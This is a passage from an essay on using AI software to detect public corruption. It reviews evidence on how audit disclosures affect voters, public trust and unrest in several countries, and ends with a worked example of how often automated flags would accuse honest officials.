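Even an honest count of alerts would not show whether corruption fell. Alerts may rise because there is more corruption or because engineers added more rules. They may fall because officials became more honest or because they learned what the rules look for. Low numbers of complaints are just as hard to interpret. The provincial newspaper Zhejiang Daily praises the district of Shangyu, where a data platform monitors construction projects (吴 and 董, 2026). The district spends more than 10 billion yuan a year on public works and receives fewer than ten corruption complaints about them. Without figures for similar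 districts, we can't tell whether the platform is working well or people have stopped complaining.

The studies of random audits avoided this problem by using a comparison group and, in the best cases, a measure that did not depend on the auditors, as when Olken dug up the roads. None of the systems in the table has been tested this way, so the claim that AI oversight reduces corruption currently rests on successful cases and on what we know about audits by people.

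Such a test is feasible. The closest example is a reform of payment software in the Indian state of Bihar, which did not involve AI and was evaluated in *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2020). In randomly chosen areas, local officials could draw money for a public employment scheme only to cover spending they had documented. Spending fell in those areas, but a separate survey of households found no fall in the work people had done or the wages they had received, so the money saved had probably been going to officials. The number of fake households on the payroll also fell.

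China's tender programme was due to begin in selected places. Had the government drawn those places by lot, researchers could have compared the cost of public works there with the cost elsewhere. A city like Wuhan could still run a smaller test by applying its rules to every district, releasing the alerts to inspectors in half of them a year later, and comparing repair prices between the two halves. The delay would leave theft uninvestigated for a year in those districts, but inspectors could exempt the most serious alerts. With 290,000 alerts to get through in a province, they already leave some until later.

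## How do voters respond when audits expose corruption?

Auditors or inspectors receive the findings of software that flags contracts, but in a democracy those findings are likely to reach voters too. Voters can punish an official who is never convicted, which could make up for some of the cases that prosecutors drop. They can also conclude that every politician steals and stop voting. Researchers have found both reactions, but in one large set of experiments they found no reaction.

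### Brazil's 2004 elections

The CGU's lottery decided when auditors visited a municipality as well as whether they did, so some mayors eligible for a second term in October 2004 faced voters with an audit report already public, and others did not. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compared 205 mayors whose reports came out before the election with 168 whose reports came out afterwards.

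Ferraz and Finan read the reports and counted three kinds of violation: illegal procurement, diverted funds and over-invoicing. In São Francisco do Conde, for example, the town paid a firm R$5 million for about nine kilometres of road that should have cost R$1 million, and the firm gave the mayor an apartment. The counts let them compare mayors with the same number of violations, only some of whom had been exposed before the election.

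On average, mayors whose audit reports came out before the election won re-election 3.6 percentage points less often than mayors whose reports came out afterward, a gap that could easily be chance. But this average combines clean reports with damaging ones. When reports came out before the election, about 53% of mayors with a clean report won another term, compared with about 20% of those with three reported violations. When reports came out afterward, the rate stayed close to 40% however corrupt the mayors were, presumably because voters did not yet know the findings.

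After adjusting for differences between towns, Ferraz and Finan estimate that an audit report released before the election reduced a mayor's chance of re-election by seven percentage points if it listed two violations and by almost 14 if it listed three. A report listing one violation, the median number, had almost no effect, apparently because voters expected about that much corruption.

These estimates are fragile because they come from only 373 mayors. They exclude 11 towns with more than five violations, and even then the trend is significant only at the 10% level. With those towns included, the trend is about half as steep and could be due to chance. But when Ferraz and Finan included every town and allowed the trend to be curved, they found a drop of nearly 18 points at three violations, so the result does not depend entirely on excluding those towns.

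Voters responded much more strongly to audit reports in towns with local radio. Newspapers hardly reached small Brazilian towns, and only 27% of the towns in the study had a local AM station. In a town with one station, a report of three violations released before the election reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by 16 percentage points, compared with about four points in a town with none. A clean report raised it by 17 points where there was a station. Radio stations were not randomly assigned, but the pattern held when Ferraz and Finan controlled for differences in education, population density, income and inequality.

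Candidates publicised the reports too. In the small city of Viçosa, the challenger used pamphlets and a large screen downtown to tell voters what the auditors had found, and he won by 200 votes. The mayor blamed the CGU for his defeat.

These results are compatible with the later finding by Avis and his co-authors that fear of losing office explained little of the fall in corruption. Voters can punish a mayor whose report they hear about, even if few mayors expect it to happen to them. Mayors deciding whether to steal knew that an audit before the next election was unlikely.

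### Flyers that kept voters at home

Voting is compulsory in Brazil, so its elections are poorly suited to studying whether exposing corruption discourages people from voting. Chong, De La O and colleagues studied this question in 12 Mexican municipalities in *Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?* (2015). About a week before the 2009 municipal elections, they sent flyers to households in 450 randomly chosen voting precincts.

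In 150 of these precincts, the flyer gave the share of a federal infrastructure fund that the mayor had spent irregularly, according to federal auditors. In the other 300, it gave only either the share of the fund that the mayor had spent or the share of spending that went to poor areas. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of the corruption figure from the effect of getting any flyer.

The corruption figure reduced turnout by 1.3 points, from 52% of registered voters. The mayor's party lost 0.43 points and the challengers together lost 0.86. Since the challengers started with about twice as many votes, both sides lost roughly 2.5% of their support, so the mayor's party lost no ground to its rivals.

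Turnout fell by seven points where the auditors had found more than 66% of the money misspent, but only two of the 12 municipalities were in that group. The effect did not grow steadily with corruption. Turnout fell by 1.8 points where no more than a third of the money was misspent, and hardly at all where the share was between one and two thirds.

Chong and colleagues suggest that voters treated the mayor's record as evidence about politicians in general. The flyers lowered support for challengers by 3.6 points in the three municipalities where the challenger came from the local congress, and by 0.6 points elsewhere. In precincts without flyers, only 17% of people surveyed approved of the local congress's work, about half the share who approved of mayors' work. Three municipalities are too few to rule out other explanations, but this one is plausible because voters have little reason to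 choose a challenger who looks no better.

The timing may also have mattered. The flyers arrived after the campaign period set by Mexican law had ended, so no challenger could use the findings to ask for votes, as one did in Viçosa.

### Six trials with no overall effect

One experiment can mislead, and researchers are more likely to publish results that show an effect. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports on seven research teams that tried to avoid both problems. They agreed in advance on a common experiment and analysis, and promised to publish whatever they found. Six teams completed their trials, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. The pooled data cover about 24,000 voters.

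Each team gave voters neutral information about a politician's record, by flyer, text message or video, within two months before an election. The researchers separated voters who received good news, usually meaning a better record than they had expected, from those who received bad news. Good news raised support for the incumbent by 0.6 points and bad news raised it by 0.4, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero. Turnout did not detectably change either. Of 18,886 alternative versions of the analysis, fewer than 1% showed a significant effect on how people voted.

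The information apparently failed at an early step, because on average it did not change what voters thought of their politicians' integrity or effort.

These trials were designed to reliably detect changes of about five percentage points in vote choice or four in turnout, so they could have missed a fall of 1.3 points like the one in Mexico. Some of the information given to voters was also unrelated to corruption. The team in Benin described legislators' work in the assembly, and the team in Burkina Faso described public services.

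### Why the results differ

Voters' expectations explain part of the disagreement. Larreguy, Marshall and colleagues ran the Mexican trial in this group and analysed it in more detail in *Priors Rule* (2022). Before the 2015 municipal elections, they distributed leaflets in randomly chosen precincts showing what share of the infrastructure fund the auditors had found misspent, which averaged 21%. The leaflets *raised* the vote share of the mayor's party by about two points, mainly where the auditors had found little wrong or where voters already thought badly of the party.

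Turnout fell by about one point where the leaflets reported that 20–30% of the money was misspent, which surprised few people. It rose by about half a point where they reported either no misspending or more than half the money misspent. The proposed explanation is that mildly bad news keeps lukewarm supporters at home, while a surprise makes people angry or impressed enough to vote. The researchers had no pre-election survey, so they estimated what voters had expected from interviews after the election with people who got no leaflet.

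They suggest that voters in the 2009 experiment also expected a lot of corruption. This explanation fits most of the 12 municipalities better than the two worst ones. In those two, people who got the corruption flyer became much more likely to call their local government dishonest but still voted less. The survey behind that comparison included only about 150 people from precincts with the corruption flyer, across all 12 municipalities, so it is not conclusive.

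The credibility of the information probably matters, but the evidence for this is thin. *Information and electoral accountability* (2019), a brief from the International Growth Centre, a research organisation that advises developing countries, concludes that information has the greatest effect when it is new, credible and well timed. But in a comparison they had not planned in advance, Dunning and colleagues found no sign that the information had a greater effect on voters who thought its source more credible.

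The number of people who hear the news at once seems to matter more. *Publicizing Malfeasance* (Larreguy, Marshall and Snyder, 2020) compared neighbouring precincts in Mexico that received different numbers of radio and television stations because of antenna power or hills. This is better evidence about the media than Brazil's, since neighbouring precincts are otherwise much alike. When an audit came out before an election, each extra local station increased voters' punishment for high misspending, or their reward for none, by up to one percentage point. Extra stations from outside the municipality had no such effect, and they seem to have drawn audiences away from local news, since local stations made no significant difference where they competed with 20 or more outside stations.

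The newest trial spread audit results through Facebook ads. For *Mass Political Information on Social Media*, Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues (2024) worked with Borde Político, a Mexican transparency group that bought the ads in the week before the 2018 municipal elections. The researchers randomly assigned 128 municipalities to have the ads target none, 20% or 80% of their electorate.

In targeted areas, the ads raised the vote share of the mayor's party by six to seven percentage points if the mayor was in the cleaner half. The gain was seven to eight points where the ads targeted 80% of the municipality and two to three where they targeted 20%. With 80% targeted, the party's vote share rose almost as much in the neighbourhoods that the ads skipped. Only about 15% of targeted adults watched at least three seconds of an ad, so Enríquez and colleagues conclude that most of the effect came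 from people talking to each other. The effect was also larger where more residents were Facebook friends.

But voters did not significantly punish the parties of the worse half, possibly because many swing voters had already settled on MORENA, a new party that won widely that year.

| Study | How voters learned | Effect on votes | Effect on turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferraz and Finan, Brazil 2004 | Published audits, radio, campaigns | Re-election chance down almost 14 points at three violations | Not studied |
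| Chong and colleagues, Mexico 2009 | Flyers | Incumbents and challengers both lost about 2.5% of their votes | Down 1.3 points |
| Larreguy and colleagues, Mexico 2015 | Leaflets | Incumbents' share up about 2 points | Between down 1 and up 0.5 |
| Dunning and colleagues, five countries | Flyers, texts, videos | None detected | None detected |
| Enríquez and colleagues, Mexico 2018 | Facebook ads | Cleaner incumbents up 6–7 points | Up about 1 point |

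Voters reacted most strongly where a whole town could hear the news. The studies in the table also differ in country, year and type of information, so comparing them can't prove that reach was the reason. But in the Facebook trial, which varied reach at random, voters also reacted more strongly when the news could reach more people.

Timing seems to matter less than one might expect. Ferraz and Finan found no significant difference in effect between reports published just before the election and those published earlier. The 2009 Mexican flyers used audits of spending from two years before. Publishing before an election also does not guarantee lasting honesty, as the Puerto Rican audits showed.

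Voters also need someone better to vote for. In *Information Provision, Voter Coordination, and Electoral Accountability*, Arias, Balán and colleagues studied social networks in the 2015 Mexican experiment. In well-connected precincts, the leaflets led voters to unite behind a challenger only where they already thought the challengers were less corrupt than the mayor's party.

### Losing office and losing voters

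Voters do not destabilize institutions by removing corrupt mayors, even many at once, or by rewarding honest ones, which they did at least as often in these studies.

Abstention is more worrying because, in the 2009 experiment, the exposed party kept its share of the votes cast, so its rivals gained nothing and it had little reason to behave better. Still, a fall in turnout from 52% to about 51% doesn't disrupt an election, and people who skip one may vote in the next. Abstention would become a sign of instability if it persisted because people had stopped believing that elections could change anything.

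Under the definition used here, a losing candidate who rejects the result is a more direct threat. The mayor of Viçosa blamed the auditors for his 200-vote defeat. If the audit report had been wrong, he would have had a serious case that it cost him the election.

### If software reported on every office

None of these researchers gave voters findings produced by AI, and none covered every office in a country at once. Any prediction of how voters would respond to such audits is an inference from smaller releases of audits done by people.

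Constant audit findings would change what voters expect. Auditors found at least one violation in about 73% of the towns in Ferraz and Finan's sample. If software published similar results everywhere, voters would learn that one violation is normal and might react only to unusually good or bad records. That would be an improvement, since voters' beliefs in the six trials had almost no relation to politicians' records. But voters could also decide that all politicians are corrupt, a belief that seems to have reduced turnout in Mexico. Publishing comparisons would not necessarily prevent this, since the six teams already compared each politician with others and it made no detectable difference.

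Auditing every office could make it easier for voters to judge challengers. If the challenger is a former mayor or runs a neighbouring town, the same database would include both candidates' records, unlike the Mexican flyers. A newcomer, however, would have no record to flag and would look clean whether or not he was honest.

Software that reads every contract could produce thousands of flags a week, but voters would have no more time to read them than they do now. Most people would hear only about the flags that a journalist, campaigner or party chose to publicize. A national website with a page for each town would probably have little effect in towns without local media. Parties would willingly publicize flags, but they would concentrate on those against their opponents.

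Auditors could be accused of timing reports to influence an election. Brazil's lottery avoided this by deciding at random which mayors faced a report before the vote. A system that runs continuously would need a fixed publication schedule to prevent the same accusation. It could also stop publishing new findings for the last few months before an election. The Dutch audit described earlier took about 12 weeks from draft to publication, including the minister's reply, which suggests a pause of roughly three months. Campaigners could still use older findings, which officials would have had time to answer. The pause might weaken accountability only slightly, since earlier reports in Brazil seem to have affected votes about as much as late ones, but theft late in a mayor's term would stay hidden until after the vote.

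The pause would not help if the published findings were unproven flags. Suppose voters treated a flag as they treated an auditor's finding in Brazil, and a mayor had one real violation and two false flags. On Ferraz and Finan's estimates, the false flags would reduce his chance of re-election by about 14 percentage points, even if investigators cleared him of them a month after the vote. Voters might discount flags from software, but they might also trust them more because a machine seems neutral. Researchers could test this by showing voters the same finding, randomly described as either a software alert or a violation that auditors had confirmed.

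Corruption that audits miss would distort elections too. In Brazilian towns with a radio station, a clean report raised a mayor's chance of re-election by 17 percentage points, and candidates with good reports used them in their campaigns. A mayor who kept his theft out of the records the software checks could campaign on a clean result, and voters would reasonably believe him.

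## Does exposing corruption reduce trust or cause unrest?

Voting out a corrupt official is orderly, but exposing corruption could also erode public trust or set off violent unrest. News accounts of such damage often don't separate the possible effects of the corruption, its exposure and the failure to punish it. Suppose auditors report that a mayor stole the school budget, prosecutors do nothing for two years, and a crowd burns down the town hall. The crowd may have been angry about the schools for years, been shocked by the report, or given up on the prosecutors.

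Each explanation needs its own comparison:

| Suspected cause | What to compare |
|---|---|
| The corruption itself | Towns with a lot of corruption and towns with little, none of it exposed |
| Its exposure | Equally corrupt towns, only some of them exposed |
| The failure to punish it | Towns with equally bad exposures, only some followed by punishment |

If corruption itself causes distrust and unrest, software that reduces it should eventually calm a country. If exposing corruption causes them, the same software would unsettle the country, at least at first. If they come from the failure to punish corruption, the result depends on whether the courts can handle the cases the software uncovers.

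### Trust after a scandal

Spanish newspapers reported 557 local corruption scandals between 1999 and November 2009, most of them about politicians who took bribes to change land-use plans. *Does Corruption Erode Trust in Government?* (Solé-Ollé and Sorribas-Navarro, 2014) matched towns that had a scandal with similar towns that did not, and surveyed residents in late 2009. A scandal moved about 7% of residents from trusting local politicians to distrusting them. The figure was about 11% among people who followed local politics through the media and did not share the accused party's ideology. It was close to zero among people who shared the ideology and relied on word of mouth or the town hall for news.

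The study also helps separate the effect of exposure from that of corruption itself. Some towns that were scandal-free at the time of the 2009 survey had scandals between 2010 and 2013, and many Spanish scandals of those years concerned older misconduct. If hidden corruption lowered trust by itself, through bad services or rumours, residents of these towns should already have been less trusting in 2009, but they were not. Solé-Ollé and Sorribas-Navarro ran this test to check their matching, but it also suggests that exposure was what lowered trust. The test covers only 75 towns, though, and some of the corruption may have begun after the survey.

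*Trust no more?* (Solé Ollé and Sorribas, 2018), a later version of the study, found that residents' perceptions of corruption gradually returned to their earlier level, but trust took longer to recover. The paper attributes the delay to side effects of the scandals, such as fragmented councils and strained budgets.

Mobile internet exposes people to many kinds of news about their government. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined Gallup surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries with data on the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for video. Coverage reached different regions of a country in different years, so they could compare regions that had it with regions that did not yet have it. Over a decade, 39% of an average region's population gained coverage. This lowered the share of people with confidence in the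 national government by 2.5 percentage points, from 51%, and raised the share who thought the government corrupt by 1.4 points, from 77%. If the effect is proportional, extending coverage to a region's whole population would lower confidence by about six points.

The effect varied in ways that suggest people were learning about real misconduct. Confidence fell only where governments did not censor the internet, and it rose in the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark. Older networks, which carried calls and texts but little internet, did not lower confidence. People noticed actual corruption incidents more in regions with 3G. But the networks also carried false stories, and Guriev and colleagues had no data to measure how much of the fall those stories caused.

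Investigations can lower trust even when the government runs them to win support. Wang and Dickson, in *How corruption investigations undermine regime support*, surveyed about 8,000 people in the same 49 Chinese cities and districts, roughly half in 2010, before President Xi's anti-corruption campaign, and half in 2014, during it. Every 200 officials investigated in a province between the surveys, about the provincial average, reduced support for the central party by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. Support fell among people who had thought officials honest, but not among those who already thought them dishonest.

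Wang and Dickson note that this is the effect of additional cases, not of the campaign as a whole. The campaign might have raised support in every province even if each extra case slightly reduced it. The estimate is also a poor guide to what 10,000 AI-generated cases would do, because the loss depends on surprise and there is a limit to how much people can be surprised.

A fall in trust is not always harmful. Someone who learns that the mayor steals should trust him less, and a survey that records this drop reflects better-informed citizens. Low trust threatens stability when citizens also distrust people who did nothing wrong, or stop paying taxes or accepting election results.

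### Does punishment restore trust?

Trust can fall even when officials are punished. In June 2013, during a national survey in Argentina, a court sentenced Carlos Menem, the president for most of the 1990s, to seven years in prison for illegal arms sales. Newspapers celebrated, but people interviewed in the week after the sentence trusted Congress, the parties and even the courts less than those interviewed the week before. The share who intended to cast an invalid vote was also 8.6 percentage points higher among those interviewed after the sentence.

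In October 2009, a Costa Rican court sentenced former president Rafael Ángel Calderón to five years for embezzlement. Trust fell across the government there too, including in the judiciary, although the sample was smaller and the estimates less precise. Perhaps the verdicts mainly reminded people of the original scandals. Argentines may also have thought Menem got off lightly because his senate seat protected him from prison, but Calderón had no such protection.

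These comparisons cover only a week or two before and after a verdict, and the longer-term effects may differ. *Exploring the dynamics of corruption perceptions in sustained anti-corruption campaigns* (Pan, Shu and Ye) summarises a growing body of evidence that investigations make people think worse of officials at first and later lead them to think corruption has fallen. *What Makes Anticorruption Punishment Popular?* (Tsai, Trinh and Liu, 2021) suggests that punishment could build support in authoritarian countries by showing that the government can finish what it starts and that it has moral commitments.

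The closest evidence on how AI audits would affect trust comes from Brazil's audit lottery. Barbabela's *Anti-corruption Audits and Citizens’ Trust in Audit and Auditee Institutions* compared survey answers from 21 municipalities audited by the CGU, the federal audit agency, with answers from 64 unaudited ones. People in audited municipalities reported slightly less trust in their local government and in the CGU, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Where auditors had found serious corruption, trust in the local government was about the same as elsewhere, but trust in the CGU was 0.385 standard deviations lower.

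Residents might blame the auditors because mayors influence local radio and can present an audit as persecution. Another possible reason is that nothing seemed to happen after the audits. In Água Clara, auditors described more than 50 irregularities in 2007, but investigators did not carry out search warrants until 2014. In Nova Lima, auditors found a suspiciously expensive sewage plant in 2008, and a court sentenced the former mayor in 2016. Trust in both the town hall and the CGU was lower the longer ago the audit had taken place, which fits the second explanation. However, the finding about the auditors rests on 162 people in ten towns, corruption was not randomly assigned to towns, and Barbabela does not claim that the audits caused the difference.

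None of these studies compares equally bad exposures that did and did not lead to punishment, so the third cause remains the least tested. The nearest evidence concerns votes. *Corruption scandals, voter information, and accountability* (Costas-Pérez, Solé-Ollé and Sorribas-Navarro, 2012) found that Spanish incumbents lost up to 14% of their vote when they faced charges and heavy press coverage, but lost none when the courts dismissed the case. Voters apparently pay attention to how a case ends, so an audit office that publishes AI flags should publish the outcome of each case as prominently as the flag.

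### Italy's first-time voters

The loss of trust can last a long time, as it did in Italy. Between 1992 and 1994, magistrates in the Clean Hands investigation uncovered a system in which firms paid political parties for public contracts. About 23% of members of parliament faced charges, including around 75% of those in the two main governing parties. Both parties dissolved, including the Christian Democrats, who had governed since 1948.

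*Never Forget the First Time* (Aassve, Daniele and Le Moglie, 2018) used a 2017 survey of 1,442 Italians to compare people who first voted in the 1994 election, at the height of the corruption scandal, with people of other ages. Its premise was that young people's political views are easier to change and that people pay unusual attention to politics when they first get the vote. In 2017, the 1994 group's trust in parliament, government and the civil service was still lower, by 22–35% of a standard deviation. Surveys from 1996 and 2001 showed the same gap.

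According to Todesco's *Scars Are Forever. Corruption Episodes Haunt Democracies for Decades*, a university summary of the published article, this group was also 9% more likely to vote for a populist party in 2018, with nearly all of the increase going to the right-wing Lega. Their trust in the police and the media was normal, so the scandal seems to have damaged trust only in the institutions it involved.

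The comparison is clever but weak. The 1994 group covers only about two years of births, probably around 50 of the 1,442 people surveyed. Their first election was also the first after the old parties collapsed, and Silvio Berlusconi, a media owner, won power in it within months of entering politics. The study therefore can't show whether these voters were affected by the corruption, the trials or what replaced the old parties.

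### Brazil's Lava Jato

Sergio Moro, a Brazilian judge, published an admiring article about Clean Hands in 2004. Ten years later he was the judge in Lava Jato ("car wash"), which became the largest corruption investigation in Brazil's history. Police and prosecutors in Curitiba found that construction firms had formed a cartel, overcharged the state oil company Petrobras, and passed part of the money to its managers and to political parties. By the time the Curitiba task force closed in February 2021, it had won convictions against 174 people and recovered about R$4.3 billion.

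Moro convicted former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of corruption in 2017. Lula went to prison in April 2018 while leading the polls for that year's presidential election, and the electoral court barred him from running. Jair Bolsonaro, a far-right congressman who campaigned against corruption, won and made Moro his justice minister.

Defenders of the investigation point out that powerful Brazilians had rarely gone to prison before it. Executives confessed, firms returned money, and three appeal judges unanimously upheld Lula's conviction. Critics say the prosecutors used long pre-trial detention to obtain plea bargains, and that Moro was never neutral. In 2016 he released a recording of a phone call between Lula and the sitting president, Dilma Rousseff. In 2019 the news site The Intercept published leaked messages in which he advised the lead prosecutor on the case. Moro and the prosecutors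 did not accept the messages as authentic and said criminals had stolen them.

The Supreme Court annulled Lula's convictions in 2021. It ruled that the Curitiba court had lacked jurisdiction and, separately, that Moro had been biased. It did not rule on whether Lula was guilty. In 2023 one of its justices also threw out evidence supplied by the construction firm Odebrecht, and courts have since annulled many other cases. The leaks do not disprove the corruption at Petrobras, but the criticism of Moro is hard to answer, because a trial is not fair when the judge coaches one side. Italy's Mani Pulite investigation, which was Moro's model, raises similar doubts. In *Judicial Populism and Corruption Prosecutions in the Mani Pulite Operation*, Manzi argues that the Italian prosecutors broke a vast system of corruption but relied on a populist interpretation of criminal rules.

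Lava Jato probably does not fully explain Rousseff's impeachment in 2016, Bolsonaro's election, or the January 2023 riot, in which his supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace because they rejected his defeat by Lula. Brazil also went through a deep recession in 2015 and 2016, and Congress impeached Rousseff over budget accounting rather than bribes. Aassve and colleagues cite an analysis by Claudio Ferraz, co-author of the studies of the audit lottery, that found no effect of corruption on votes for Bolsonaro.

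Brazil's Lava Jato investigation probably did more lasting harm to trust in the courts than in politicians. Its supporters watched judges undo it, while people who thought it was political learned that the trial judge had been biased. Prosecutors who used AI to build cases faster would face the same danger, because one procedural error could lead courts to overturn hundreds of convictions.

### Three uprisings

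In **Guatemala**, prosecutors and the UN-backed International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala announced in April 2015 that they had found a customs fraud ring. Importers had paid bribes to avoid duties, and Vice-President Roxana Baldetti's private secretary allegedly led the ring. Tens of thousands of people protested in the capital, and the protests continued every week. Baldetti resigned in May. In August investigators accused President Otto Pérez Molina of helping to run the scheme. Congress voted unanimously to remove his immunity, and he resigned the next day.

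The protests were almost entirely peaceful, and Guatemala held its general election four days after the resignation, with about 70% turnout. People threatened by the investigations later damaged the country's institutions. The new president, Jimmy Morales, turned against the commission after it investigated his family and his party, and he ended its mandate in 2019. Dozens of prosecutors and judges then fled the country as the attorney general's office opened cases against them. In 2022 a court sentenced Pérez Molina and Baldetti to 16 years each. In 2023 Bernardo Arévalo, whose party grew out of the 2015 protests, won the presidency, and he took office despite the attorney general's attempts to overturn the result.

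In **Nepal**, unrest broke out in 2025 without a published audit or leak. That summer, young people shared pictures of politicians' children with designer clothes and on foreign holidays, while about a fifth of the country's young people had no job. On 4 September the government blocked 26 social media platforms that had failed to register with it. On 8 September police fired on demonstrators in Kathmandu and killed 19 people. The next day, crowds burned parliament, the Supreme Court and the main government offices, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. More than 70 people died in all.

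Nepal's institutions recovered faster than might have been expected after the fires. A former chief justice led an interim government, and voters elected a new parliament in March 2026. The Rastriya Swatantra Party (RSP), founded in 2022, won the election, and Balendra Shah, a former rapper and mayor of Kathmandu, became prime minister.

Accountability has been slower. In March 2026 an official inquiry held the former political leaders, police and administrators responsible and called for criminal investigations, but the government hesitated to publish the report, Matrika Dahal reported in the newspaper Kantipur. In July another panel found no basis for charging senior security officials, partly because forensic evidence was missing, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Panel finds no basis to prosecute security chiefs over September killings* (2026). The home minister refused to accept the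 panel's report.

Each side now emphasizes the other's violence. The old parties stress the arson of 9 September, while the RSP government stresses the shootings of 8 September, according to the Kathmandu Post's *Two days of Gen Z uprising, two versions of what happened* (2026). Lily Thapa of the national human rights commission complained in Online Khabar that the government included people the commission had recommended investigating. In October, a committee recommended dropping about 100 cases against protesters for reasons such as weak evidence, according to Peoples' Review's *Panel recommends withdrawal of 100 cases against Gen Z protesters* (2026).

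The **Philippines** is the closest example of a government auditing itself in public. After heavy floods in July 2025, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. accused officials and contractors of stealing money meant for flood defences. His office listed the projects on a website where citizens could report problems, and he announced that 15 contractors had received about a fifth of the 545 billion pesos spent since 2022. People checked and found that some of the flood walls did not exist. Witnesses at legislative hearings accused members of Congress of taking kickbacks, and the speaker of the House, a cousin of Marcos, denied wrongdoing but resigned.

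On 21 September tens of thousands of people marched in Manila. Most were peaceful, but some fought the police near the presidential palace, and officers arrested more than 200. Marcos stayed in office. Two of the three members of the investigative commission he had created left in December. Prosecutors still brought charges, and in January 2026 a former senator, Ramon Revilla Jr., surrendered in a case over a project that investigators say was never built.

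The clearest damage in the Philippines was to public spending. Public construction fell by about a quarter in the third quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, and economic growth dropped to 4%, partly as a result. The government also removed new locally funded flood-control projects from its 2026 budget. Stopping corrupt payments was sensible, but the country still needs flood control. Some officials may have been afraid to approve projects, as inspected officials in China seem to have been.

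These cases give mixed support to the idea that exposure causes unrest. The most detailed exposure, in Guatemala, led to the most peaceful protests. The worst violence was in Nepal, where there was no official exposure and the immediate triggers were censorship and police gunfire. The outcomes may have differed because Guatemalans could see prosecutors and then Congress acting on their complaint, while Nepalis could not. This is only a hypothesis, since it rests on three countries.

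### Exposures that passed quietly

People remember these cases because protests followed, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often exposure leads to unrest. Estimating that requires a list of exposures compiled without regard to what happened afterward.

Brazil's audit lottery allows a rough estimate of how often exposing corruption leads to serious unrest. A little under half of the CGU's 2,241 audits found severe corruption, or roughly 1,000. None of the studies of the programme described here reports a riot or a postponed election as a result. When an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, the upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). If none of these exposures caused serious unrest, the rate for such audits is therefore below about 0.3%. Nobody seems to have counted protests systematically, so small ones may be missing.

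The 2016 Panama Papers are a useful second test because the same leak reached many countries on the same day. Journalists published records from a law firm that set up offshore companies, including companies linked to about 140 politicians and officials from more than 50 countries. Little happened in most of these countries, but in Iceland thousands of people protested and the prime minister stepped aside within days, without serious violence. In Pakistan, the Supreme Court removed the prime minister the following year.

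The absence of unrest or lost trust does not prove that exposing corruption was harmless. China's inspectors had investigated about 350,000 officials by October 2017, but people there have few safe ways to protest. Guriev and colleagues found no loss of confidence in government in countries that censor the internet, probably because the news did not reach people rather than because they forgave the corruption.

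How people react to exposed corruption seems to depend heavily on conditions at the time. Guriev and colleagues describe research by Manacorda and Tesei showing that early mobile phone networks helped Africans organise protests during economic downturns. They also mention two Tunisian street vendors who set themselves on fire a few months apart. Apparently nobody filmed the first, and his death had no political consequences. Someone filmed the second, Mohamed Bouazizi, and the video helped start the Arab Spring. Governments that look only at the content of an audit report will therefore predict the public's reaction poorly.

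Brazil's audit lottery exposed about 60 towns at a time over 12 years, so each scandal stayed local. AI audits could expose 1,000 towns in a week, and residents of all of them would be angry at once, perhaps during a recession. The 0.3% figure does not apply to that case, because the exposures would no longer be independent. The fixed publication schedule that would protect elections could also prevent this if it spread the findings out. But a government that controls the schedule can delay findings about its allies, so an outside body should set it.

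### Corruption that keeps the peace

Some scholars think hidden corruption can keep a country stable. Samuel Huntington argued in 1968 that it could work much like reform, by giving excluded groups a share in the system and less reason to attack it. Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast made a related argument in 2009, that in many societies powerful people refrain from fighting because peace protects the privileges they live on. On this view, software that exposed those privileges could restart a war.

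After a long civil war, South Sudan's leaders bought the loyalty of rival commanders with oil money, much of it through inflated army payrolls. In 2012 the government stopped oil production in a dispute with Sudan, and at the end of 2013 the army split and civil war broke out. Alex de Waal, who studies the region, argues that the money had held the settlement together and that war came when it ran out. The case supports Huntington's argument, since the payments did buy several years of relative peace. But the arrangement failed because it depended on a constant supply of stolen money, not because of an audit.

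Others see corruption as a direct cause of instability. Sarah Chayes, who worked in Afghanistan for years, argues that officials' extortion drove ordinary people towards the Taliban. In Iraq, the Islamic State captured Mosul in June 2014 from an army that was much larger on paper. That November the prime minister announced that the army had been paying 50,000 soldiers who did not exist or did not turn up. Their commanders had been taking the wages, which kept the officers loyal but left the army unable to fight.

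The two sides disagree partly because they consider different time periods. Shared theft can keep the peace for a few years while gradually weakening the state in ways that go unnoticed. Exposure is therefore most dangerous in the few places where the people who would lose money also command troops. A militia leader with 5,000 invented soldiers on his payroll could start a war over an audit, whereas a Brazilian mayor or a Spanish councillor could not. Matching that payroll against identity records would reveal the invented soldiers in an afternoon.

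Leaving such a payroll alone is also risky, as Mosul showed. A government could first replace the hidden payments with open ones, such as pensions for former fighters and salaries for soldiers confirmed by a headcount. It could audit the new payments from the first day, before anyone comes to depend on stealing them.

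## How often would AI accuse honest officials?

Most of the exposures described so far rested on findings that auditors, prosecutors or journalists had already checked. An AI flag comes before any such check, and when corruption is rare, most flags can fall on honest people, as in the earlier example of 50 flagged contracts.

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on the base rate of corruption, the tool's detection rate (the share of corrupt cases it flags), and its false-positive rate (the share of honest cases it flags).

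precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The top of the fraction is the share of all cases that are both corrupt and flagged, and the bottom is the share that the tool flags, corrupt or not.

Suppose a government runs a tool on 100,000 contracts, of which 1% are corrupt. The tool flags 90% of the corrupt contracts and 5% of the honest ones. That makes 900 correct flags and 4,950 false ones, a precision of about 15%. With a different base rate, the same tool does much better or much worse:

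| Corrupt share of 100,000 cases | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 47% | 42,300 | 2,650 | 94% |

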